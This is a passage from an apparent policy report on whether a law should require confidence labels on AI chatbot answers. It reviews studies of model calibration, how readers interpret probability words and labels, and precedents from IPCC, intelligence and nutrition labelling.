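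Models assign slightly different probabilities to words than people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with norms from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave the hedges higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, some of whom put it near zero and others near 50%. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore expect a lower risk than the model assigns to that word.

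Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word represented. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by 15. GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, missed by 27 points, worse than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. A word that such a model chooses for itself would be a poor basis for a label.

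Even a consistent word may not match how often the model is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had GPT-4o answer questions using confidence phrases, then fitted a number to each phrase to best predict whether the answer was correct. The table compares these fitted numbers, from one set of science questions, with the numbers people give the phrases.

| Phrase | People | Weight fitted to GPT-4o |
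|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

The weights are not accuracy rates, so the zero for "likely" doesn't mean that every answer labelled "likely" was wrong. But the mismatch also appeared on a set of school maths problems, where converting GPT-4o's phrases to the numbers people assign them gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Weights fitted to one model worked fairly well on others, but no single set suited every model.

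A safer method is to calculate a score first and then convert it to a word. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether models could do the conversion, using seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". On a measure of whether models gave stronger words to higher probabilities, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the other eight scored 0.78 or lower. No model was good at describing how uncertain the probability itself was, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37.

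A simple lookup table would convert confidence estimates into hedges without error, so a provider doesn't need a language model for this step. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes roughly this approach. Its method splits an answer into assertions, estimates confidence in them, and adds hedges chosen from confidence bands, which are based on how people interpret 35 expressions.

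### What readers infer from unlabelled prose

Readers judge confidence from the prose whether or not there is a label. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 human ratings of how confident 10,000 AI-written statements sounded. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by their most reliable raters, which left about a quarter. If everyone had rated like that reliable group, they would have kept roughly two-thirds. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless paid raters, but people probably also disagree about how confident a hedged sentence sounds.

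The team trained software on such ratings to estimate how confident an answer would sound to a reader, then compared the estimates with accuracy. For GPT-5 mini's ordinary answers to hard factual questions, the expected calibration error was 0.48. Telling the model to hedge when unsure reduced the error to 0.34, which is still large.

On two easier sets of questions, the confidence expressed in GPT-5 mini's ordinary prose was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57. When the model gave a number instead, the AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.79. The numbers were somewhat worse calibrated than the prose, but a provider can correct that by recalibrating them. The higher AUROCs are a good argument for labels, because labels can include a useful warning that the model's ordinary prose leaves out.

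A small "60%" label may be less effective as a warning when the answer runs to several fluent paragraphs. Petridis and colleagues cite research by Mark Steyvers and others in which longer explanations made readers more confident in an answer, regardless of its accuracy.

### Comparing the formats

The table compares five ways of showing the same score. Some of the misreadings it lists, particularly those for colours and hedged sentences, are plausible risks rather than measured effects.

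| Format | Precision | Likely misreading | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | High, sometimes more than the score deserves | The share that is right, or proof of checking | Screen readers can read it aloud; harder for people who struggle with numbers |
| Word, such as "likely" | Low, because it covers a range | Readers supply different numbers | Easy to read, but hard to translate consistently |
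| Colour on every claim | Low without a key | Green means "verified" | Needs a text version for blind and some colour-blind readers |
| Highlighting doubtful claims only | One cut-off | Unmarked text is safe | Quick to scan, but also needs a text version |
| Hedged sentence | Low | Politeness, or doubt among experts | Works in speech as well as text |

Readers' preferences alone aren't enough to choose a label format. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred colour on every phrase, but the researchers had written the answers and scores by hand. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), the 12 participants ranked richer displays as more useful, but adding explanations to coloured highlights didn't raise their quiz scores.

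Warren and colleagues found that the words "high" and "low" produced slightly more initial trust than percentages. More trust isn't necessarily better, because many of the answers were wrong. The formats did not differ significantly in how accurate people thought the answers were.

A percentage with a word beside it is probably the best default for a law. The number limits how differently readers can interpret the word, and the word helps those who find numbers difficult. Colour could supplement both but shouldn't be the only indicator of confidence.

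### What a legal standard would have to fix

The standard should define the number on a label as the estimated chance that the claim is true on the date of the answer. "85% likely to be true" is clearer than "85% confident", which leaves unclear what the system is confident about. The page should also state who or what checked the claim, for example "Software estimated this; no person checked it." Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what scores mean, but their experiment didn't test whether an explanation leads readers to interpret a score the same way. A regulator could test this cheaply by showing people a draft label and asking them to choose among the four meanings from the interviews.

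Labels need particular care when the claim itself contains a probability, because readers can confuse the two. "Serious side effects are unlikely (90%)" is supposed to mean that the statement is probably true, but a hurried patient could read it as a 90% risk of side effects. Writing "90% likely to be true" would help, and giving the actual risk, such as "about 1 in 100 people", would help more.

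Confidence scores for claims in long answers have often been wrong by ten points or more, so distinguishing 84% from 85% is false precision. Bands reflect the scores' accuracy better, though a small change in a score near the edge of a band can change the label. Printing the range, as in "likely (70–85%)", at least shows readers how wide the band is. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already use scales of this kind.

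Their scales cover events that may be very unlikely, whereas a chatbot should normally remove or rewrite a claim that it gives a 10% chance of being true. A scale for AI answers therefore needs finer distinctions between high probabilities. Claims labelled 90% should be wrong ten times as often as those labelled 99%, but words alone can't convey this difference. In the figures that Duan and colleagues compiled, people interpreted both "absolutely certain" and "almost certain" as 92% on average.

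Every provider should use the same published table to convert confidence scores to words, with a tested version in each language. The table should avoid negative terms where possible, because people disagree more about what they mean and don't treat them as exact opposites of the positive terms. In the norms used by Petridis and colleagues, the average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, whereas exact opposites would add up to 100.

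The rule also has to cover hedges in the answer's text. If a sentence contains "probably" and also has a 70% label, a reader may discount the claim twice. Providers should express the system's uncertainty only in the label, but keep hedges that report a real scientific dispute.

**Overlapping claims.** In the Marie Curie example, the words "the only person to win in two sciences" contained two claims: that she won in two sciences and that nobody else has. Suppose their scores are 90% and 97%. The phrase is true only if both claims are true, and the chance of that lies between 87% and 90%:

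0.90 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.87

If the label showed the lower score, 90%, it would be at most three points too high. The error can be much larger in a dense sentence. If five claims share the same words and each scores 90%, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 50%.

When several claims share the same words, the standard could require a single mark showing the probability that all of them are true. Readers could tap the mark to see each claim and its score. The provider would have to estimate the combined probability directly instead of multiplying the scores.

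Readers disagree about how much text to mark as uncertain. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long answers. The participants chose single words, sentences, whole passages and the links between claims, and hesitated over how wide to make a mark. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers. Detailed guidelines may not settle the boundaries, because annotators in *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) still disagreed about how to split text after several rounds of guidelines. A reference splitter would have to list the claims and specify which words each one covers.

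In a second study by Mei and colleagues, participants complained that labeling sentences low, medium or high marked too much text and didn't show which part was doubtful. When the marks were more precise, some people paid little attention to the unmarked text. The standard should therefore distinguish text the system has scored as reliable from text it has not scored. A "not assessed" mark on advice and opinions would do this, but it would also make the page more cluttered.

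## Whether readers act on the labels

Showing uncertainty in AI answers changes what people do with them, but in experiments it often does not make people more accurate. One of the clearest gains came when the marks were nearly always right and the source was one click away. In the study closest to detailed labelling of ordinary chatbot answers, accuracy did not improve, and one display led people to check less.

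### Four outcomes that can change separately

Experiments measure four things that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they believe the system, and agreement is how often their final answer matches the AI's. Checking means opening a source or searching independently. Accuracy is how often people's final answer is correct.

Agreement is the easiest to misread. Many of these experiments ask people to accept or reject an AI's answer and make half of the answers wrong. On yes/no questions, accuracy is then

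accuracy = ½ × (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose an AI is right half the time and people agree with it 70% of the time. If they accept all its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, their accuracy is 80%. If they accept 40% of the right answers and all the wrong ones, it is 20%. Lower agreement is an improvement only if the additional answers people reject are mainly wrong, which reduces overreliance. Rejecting more right answers increases underreliance.

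In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so higher trust isn't good or bad in itself.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes/no questions about medicine. All had degrees and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an AI's answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could click the answer's links or use a search box before deciding.

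Participants were split into four groups of 48. The first saw no scores. The second saw a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments supporting or attacking it, each with its own score. The fourth saw shading on each word, with darker red for greater uncertainty. The diagram's scores are the closest of these to claim-level labels.

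| Outcome | No scores | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No clear change | 31.8% | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | 24.7% | No clear change |
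| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-level marks raised overall agreement, and step-level marks reduced link clicks and searches. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group, though a study of this size could miss a gain of a few points.

With word-level shading, people accepted about six percentage points more of the right answers and about six points more of the wrong ones, so they became more willing to accept answers but no better at telling which were right. Perhaps a mostly unshaded answer looked safe, though a fluent false sentence can go mostly unshaded if the model gave nearly every word in it a high probability. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

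The drop in checking with step-level marks is more worrying for a mandate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a form of "internal verification" in place of outside sources. Twelve people in the step-level group said they had not verified answers, compared with four or five in each of the other two groups with scores. Their reasons included trusting the AI and thinking it had already summarised the key information.

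However, people who saw step-level marks searched more often when the AI was wrong (about 34% of trials) than when it was right (16%), while the group without scores showed no clear difference. The people with marks still accepted about as many wrong answers as the group without scores. A likely reason is that the team had chosen questions that popular search engines could not readily answer. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, but got only half the answers right.

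The study can't establish that the level of detail caused any of these effects, because the scoring method and display changed with it. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the scores for steps and whole answers came from asking the model. The displays were a bar, a diagram and a heat map. Setting out the answer as an argument might have discouraged checking even without scores. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and display in practice. The design is reasonable for comparing realistic products, but a legislator couldn't use the results to decide whether to require labels on claims, sentences or whole answers.

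The scores may also have been poor. They came from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and the researchers deliberately did not recalibrate them or select answers with good scores. One participant noticed that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The study is therefore better evidence about a law that accepted providers' existing scores than about one that required good scores.

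### Hedges that made people more accurate

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a more encouraging result with a similar design. Their 404 participants also answered eight medical questions. The AI answers, which came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, were wrong for half the questions. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but…").

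| Outcome | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by about nine percentage points, mainly by reducing overreliance. General hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, so if a law let providers choose the wording, they could choose phrases that help readers little.

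This is weaker support for confidence labels than it seems, because the researchers added hedges without regard to whether the answer was right. A hedge therefore gave no information about which answers to doubt. Within the first-person group, people were almost equally accurate on answers with a hedge (75.7%) and without one (73.6%). The hedges seem to have made people warier of the system in general, as an effective disclaimer would. People with no AI did at least as well as those with the hedged AI, which is less surprising given how often the AI was wrong.

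First-person hedges also reduced people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A mandate would at least spread this effect across all providers.

### Better-placed trust without better decisions

A well-calibrated confidence score can lead people to trust the right answers without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and education. A model that was about 84% accurate did the same task. Some participants saw a well-calibrated score showing how often the model was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

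People relied on the model more when its score was high, as they should. Their final predictions did not become more accurate.

If a calibrated model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with 60% confidence, "no" has only a 40% chance of being right. A reader who knows nothing else should still accept the answer, so the confidence label doesn't change the best decision. The label can help only if the reader has information the model lacks or can find it.

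Zhang and colleagues also told some participants that they had a fact the model lacked, the person's marital status. Leaving that fact out had reduced the model's accuracy by only about one point, so having it probably gave participants little to add.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what helps readers judge an answer they can neither check nor work out themselves. High-school graduates judged AI solutions to very hard science and maths problems, and half of the solutions were wrong. The percentages below are calculated from the rates the study reports.

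| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 57% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments on both sides helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, though overall accuracy was only 60% and each group had only 25 people. The model's raw reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, mostly because people accepted more right answers. When readers have no other information about a claim, a reason to doubt it may be more useful than a number.

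### Rejecting answers that are right

Several interventions have reduced overreliance by making people more sceptical of all AI answers, including correct ones. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Palod and colleagues describe a similar result from Bo and others, who tested several ways of reducing reliance on AI advice. People accepted fewer wrong answers but did not get better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

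Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a label makes people reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. If a share e of the AI's answers is wrong, accuracy on yes/no questions changes by

20e − 5(1 − e) percentage points

General caution raises accuracy by 7.5 points when half the answers are wrong, as in most of these experiments. It lowers accuracy by 2.5 points when one in ten is wrong, and makes no difference when one in five is wrong. Experiments that make the AI wrong half the time therefore exaggerate the benefit of general caution, and the exaggeration grows as models improve. In ordinary use, caution often does less harm than this, since someone who doubts a true claim may take a minute to confirm it.

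In some tasks, people often rely too little on AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its predictions, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, and explanations didn't help. People who were surer of their own answer were less likely to adopt conflicting advice, with the odds falling by about 42% for each extra point on the study's confidence scale. A label saying "90% likely to be true" may have little effect on a reader who is already certain of the opposite.

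### Marks on single sentences and claims

Kamei and colleagues report the best result for marks within an answer. Their 12 participants answered multiple-choice questions about fictional company documents, so they could not rely on what they already knew. They saw an AI's summary and could open the source document with one click.

Readers got 78.1% of the questions right when no sentences were marked. Highlighting suspect sentences in one colour raised this to 84.4%. Using one colour for sentences that contradicted the source and another for sentences the source didn't support raised it to 87.5%, though the extra gain could be due to chance.

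These marks were far better than current confidence scores usually are. The detector flagged all 104 sentences that the researchers had labeled faulty when they built the test, and only 19 of the 501 they had labeled sound, so about 85% of its flags were right. When the researchers deliberately reversed the marks on some answers, people got 78.6% of the questions right, compared with 90.0% on answers with the marks left alone. The two sets of answers were different, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but bad marks seem able to remove most of the benefit.

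*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested marks on individual claims. In the study, 26 researchers edited AI-written text about scientific papers, once with ordinary citations and once with an interface that showed which claims the papers supported. The claim-level marks lowered their trust in the AI but did not make them edit the text significantly more. Participants found the page cluttered and were short of time, so many apparently kept the text even though they had become more suspicious of it.

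*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 90 people, on claims that readers could trace back to the underlying calculations. With these explanations, readers rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did without them. A regulator would want this pattern, but readers only rated the claims and did not make decisions based on them.

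Older evidence for highlighting also doesn't show whether readers would open a source. Warren and colleagues cite *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, by Do and colleagues, as showing that highlights make answers easier to validate and increase trust. Participants in that study rated three designs while imagining themselves as users. One coloured all the text from red to green, another highlighted only passages that scored below 0.5, and the third added coloured underlines with numbers.

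Law and colleagues describe an existing form of claim marking, the "Double-check response" option in Google's Gemini, which highlights dubious claims in red and accurate ones in green and gives sources for each. Users have to ask for the check, so those who do are probably more careful than average. Google doesn't appear to have published data on how often people use it, whether they open the sources, or whether they make fewer mistakes afterwards. That data would be more informative than another small laboratory study. No published experiment appears to have measured what people do with a separate probability on each claim in a long answer.

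### Do labels replace checking?

A low score is supposed to prompt readers to check a source, but they may instead assume from the score that someone has already checked the claim. The evidence on which happens is mixed.

Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* found that participants checked answers much more when the answers began with "I'm not sure". The pilot had six participants, who could view the answer's source but not search elsewhere. The table compares it with the larger studies.

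| Study | What people saw | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | First-person hedge | Viewed the source in 70% of trials instead of 30% |
| Kim and colleagues | First-person hedge | Reported their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of others |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Whole-answer score or word shading | No clear change |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Scored diagram of the reasoning | Clicked links in 31.8% of trials instead of 55.7% |
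| Kamei and colleagues | Reasons added to coloured highlights | Opened 9.1 sources per 20 answers instead of 12.3 |

A short expression of doubt seems to prompt readers to check an answer, while a display that also gives reasons can take the place of checking. A plausible reason is that "I'm not sure" leaves a question open, and an explanation appears to answer it. The pattern is tentative, because the drop that Kamei and colleagues saw could be due to chance, and the two studies of hedges used text without a score. In the Kim study, the rise in searching was clear only when comparing hedged and unhedged answers within one group. That group's average searching was not significantly higher than that of the group that saw no hedges.

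Checking less can be reasonable. If a claim labelled 98% really is that reliable, skipping the check saves time, which is one purpose of the label. The danger is false claims with high scores, such as a misconception that the model repeats consistently. *HoT* (2025) shows how a helpful display can leave such errors undetected. It highlights the facts in a question that the AI's answer relies on, and people who saw the highlights verified answers nearly 25% faster. They correctly judged 84.5% of the correct answers but only 54.8% of the wrong ones, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

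The argument that readers will rely on labels instead of checking claims is strongest against labels that come with persuasive explanations and weaker against a plain label beside a link. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the link and keeping the explanation out of the label.

### When a label is worth acting on

A simple calculation shows when a score should change what a reader does. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, r the chance that a check would reveal an error, L the loss from relying on a false claim, and c the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

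(1 − p) × r × L > c

Suppose a chatbot gives a museum's opening time. A wrong answer would waste 30 minutes, and checking takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. If the label gives 85% confidence, checking saves 0.15 × 0.8 × 30 = 3.6 minutes on average, more than the minute it takes. At 98%, it saves about half a minute. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when confidence is below about 96%.

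The label helps in this case because some scores fall above the cut-off and others below it, whereas a constant 82% would always fall on the same side. Calibration matters too, because the reader uses the score to judge which side a claim is on.

Labels make less difference when the stakes are very low or very high. Suppose a claim takes one minute to check. If an error would waste only one minute, checking isn't worthwhile, whatever the score. If an error would do as much harm as losing 3,000 minutes, even a claim scored at 99.9% is worth checking. This is a problem for proposals that limit labels to safety-critical uses, where a careful reader should check every important claim anyway. Labels could still help a nurse who has time to check only three of 25 claims choose which three to check.

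Labels are useful in more cases when claims are easy to check. People in the Kamei study needed one click to reach a document that settled the question. In the Villavicencio study, the relevant information was hard to find and harder for laypeople to interpret. A patient can learn from a percentage beside a medical claim that something may be wrong, but may need a pharmacist to find out what.

Readers who know the subject can sometimes judge a labelled claim for themselves. A lawyer who sees 60% beside a summary of a familiar case may immediately spot any mistake. A member of the public often can't, and may either ignore the label or reject a summary that is probably right. A label may therefore be least useful to the readers who most need protection, unless it leads them to a source they can understand.

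### Label fatigue

Nobody appears to have tested whether people keep noticing AI confidence labels after weeks of daily use. Participants answered eight questions in the Kim and Villavicencio studies and saw one screenshot in Warren's experiment. Even the 12 people in the Kamei study saw only 100 answers each. The researchers also varied the order of the main displays to spread the effects of fatigue across them, so the results can't show whether attention to any one display faded.

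Readers seem likely to tire of warnings if most are false alarms. The earlier estimate for a newer model's biographies put false alarms at seven flags in eight, so a reader who took a minute to check each flag would need about eight minutes to find one error. Readers have more reason to keep checking flags like those in the Kamei study, most of which were right.

People might learn to use labels better with practice, but only if they find out which claims were true, as participants in Zhang's study did after every prediction. Someone who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot usually never learns that it was wrong. Ignoring a correct warning therefore seems harmless, while checking a false alarm wastes time.

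A mandate to label every claim, including the many that nobody doubts, would make readers more likely to ignore the labels. Providers could display only the lowest scores and let readers tap to see the rest, though readers might then assume that the unlabelled text was reliable. Before making either version compulsory, a regulator could run a trial of several months in a real chatbot, with planted errors that the chatbot corrects at the end of each session. If people caught fewer of the labelled errors in the third month than in the first, the labels would be losing their effect.

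## What earlier labelling rules achieved

No government has tried compulsory confidence labels on AI answers, but climate scientists and US intelligence analysts already attach standard terms for certainty to their findings. Researchers have checked how accurate some of these labels are and what readers think they mean. Food and chemical labels are more distant comparisons, but they show how companies respond when a law makes them disclose unfavourable information. Manufacturers changed some of their products a lot, even though shoppers changed their behaviour only a little.

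### Two scales for expert uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses the probability terms set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), 2015). The table shows the two scales side by side.

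| IPCC term | Meaning | US intelligence term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

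A 60% chance is "likely" in a US intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a finding with a probability of 99.5% is "likely", "very likely" and "virtually certain". If a law copied this scale, an AI provider could label nearly every claim "likely" and seldom be wrong. The US ranges meet only at their edges, so they are a better model for such a law.

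Both systems also have a separate rating, called confidence, for the strength of the evidence. IPCC authors choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", according to how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these levels are not probabilities. The US directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

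This second rating has worked badly in US intelligence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, reports that agencies never agreed on what the levels meant and that senior readers struggled with them. It gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia and then expresses low confidence in that judgement, which makes no sense. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. A label that is nearly always "moderate" is about as useful as writing 82% beside every claim, and no outcome could prove it wrong. An AI labelling law would do better to require only a probability.

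### The work behind each label

IPCC author teams assign the terms themselves, and they have a lot of time. *Background material* for an IPCC workshop (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026) describes a process of three to four years per report, with four week-long meetings of the lead authors. For one volume of the last assessment, reviewers sent 22,000 comments in one round and 32,000 in another, and the authors had to answer every one. Governments then negotiated the summary line by line. For the next report on the physical science, the IPCC (2026) gave outside experts nearly eight weeks to review the first draft.

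The guidance asks authors to explain in the chapter how they judged the evidence for each key finding. It also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and suggests that members write down their own estimates before discussion starts.

IPCC authors can also choose what to label. The labels are for key findings, and authors can state overwhelmingly supported ones as plain fact. Authors are supposed to present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which used IPCC labels to test AI models, notes that statements with very low confidence are mostly missing from the final IPCC reports.

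Intelligence analysts work faster, but with supervision. Every agency must evaluate samples of its own reports and train its analysts each year, and an ombuds hears complaints about bias. Congress ordered such evaluations in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The directive requires evaluators to check whether analysts expressed uncertainty properly, but it does not require anyone to track whether events called "very likely" happened 80% to 95% of the time.

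An IPCC report contains thousands of findings that took hundreds of people several years. A chatbot writes each answer in seconds, and at 25 claims per answer it produces 5,000 claims in 200 answers. No expert can discuss these before the user sees them. A law that covered every claim would also rule out labelling only those that deserve the effort.

### How accurate the experts were

Many IPCC findings are about the second half of this century, so nobody can check them against what happened yet. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, called the panel's language "remarkably conservative", but they counted how often each term appeared and did not compare the terms with outcomes.

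Intelligence forecasts are easier to check. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts, made by 15 Canadian government analysts over about six years, against outcomes. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability for internal use, and their managers reviewed it. The probability was on the correct side of 50% for 94% of forecasts, and the AUROC was 0.94. In the Bouchard study, the best text-only methods for scoring AI claims in long answers reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.80, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

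The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The best-fitting correction cut the typical gap between forecast and reality from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A simpler version, which used only the numbers on the analysts' own scale and changed their 75% to 90%, cut it to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes fitted the correction on the same forecasts they tested it on, so the gain on new forecasts would probably be smaller. In a second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

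About a fifth of the numbered forecasts in the first study were never scored, usually because the analyst had worded them too vaguely to tell whether they had come true. An AI provider under a labelling law would have a reason to write vaguely too, since an auditor can't mark a vague claim wrong.

The American evidence is more mixed. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, found that forecasts in intelligence reports were "reasonably calibrated" and that events described with stronger wording happened more often. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) cites two other studies. One found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were poorly calibrated overall. The other found that 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over the years.

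The same article describes quick surveys, done without the deliberation, of nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. The questions covered international affairs, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence.

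The difference can't be attributed to deliberation alone, because the survey used different people and questions, and an analyst who chooses what to forecast can avoid the hardest topics. Still, a chatbot produces labels under conditions closer to those of the survey than to those of a reviewed intelligence report, so the good Canadian results are weak evidence that AI labels would be accurate.

### What readers took the words to mean

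*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a study in which almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight IPCC sentences and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. In every sample, the estimates were too close to 50%. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%, when the IPCC uses it to mean at least 90%.

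Readers who had the IPCC's table of definitions still misread the terms. Another group saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and came closer to the official meanings in all 17 languages. For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of correct readings. An AI label therefore needs the number beside the word, not just in a key on a separate help page.

Verma, Howgego and Padma report for the news site SciDev.Net that even then, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions. Budescu suggested to them that some readers had let their opinions about the climate affect their estimates. Readers of AI answers will also have opinions about many of the claims.

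Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues based the ranges on what Americans said the words meant, about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations fell inside them, compared with 26% for the official ranges. The revised ranges required no effort from readers. A regulator could set ranges for AI labels in the same way before any provider used the labels.

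Experts who write the reports have trouble with the terms too. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC experts what range of probabilities each term covered. For "likely" with high confidence, half of their answers fell within the official range. For "likely" with medium confidence, only 18% did. About 81% of the physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very often, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. Software that used a lookup table to match terms to probabilities would at least avoid this inconsistency.

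### Calories, salt and trans fat

Nutrition labels have been compulsory on most packaged food in the United States since the 1990s, long enough for researchers to gather good evidence on their effects. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies of labels on packages, menus and shop displays.

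| Outcome | Average change with labels |
|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% |
| Salt (sodium) in products | −8.9% |
| Trans fat in products | −64.3% |

The effect on calories may be smaller than this. A 2018 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, estimated from three trials that calorie labels on menus cut a 600-calorie meal by 47 calories. Clarke and colleagues' 2025 update, which included many more studies, estimated that people selected 1.8% fewer calories, a reduction of 11 calories.

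The change in trans fat is much larger, although the estimate comes from only three studies. The United States made manufacturers list trans fat from 2006, and many replaced it with other oils. Bad publicity and local bans also encouraged them, so labelling doesn't explain the whole change. Labels had no clear effect on the calories or saturated fat in products. Manufacturers seem to have changed the ingredients they could replace without losing customers.

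Nutrition labels are also simple to test. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration take 12 packages from different cases, mix the contents and send them to a laboratory. If the mixture contains over 20% more calories, fat, sugar or salt than the amount on the label, the label breaks the rules. Food labelled as 200 calories, for example, fails if it contains more than 240.

The 20% limit applies in only one direction, since the agency worries about food that is less healthy than its label and accepts reasonable shortfalls. Copying that for confidence labels would be a mistake, because a provider penalised only for scores that were too high could label every claim 50% and never fail.

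### Warnings on everything in California

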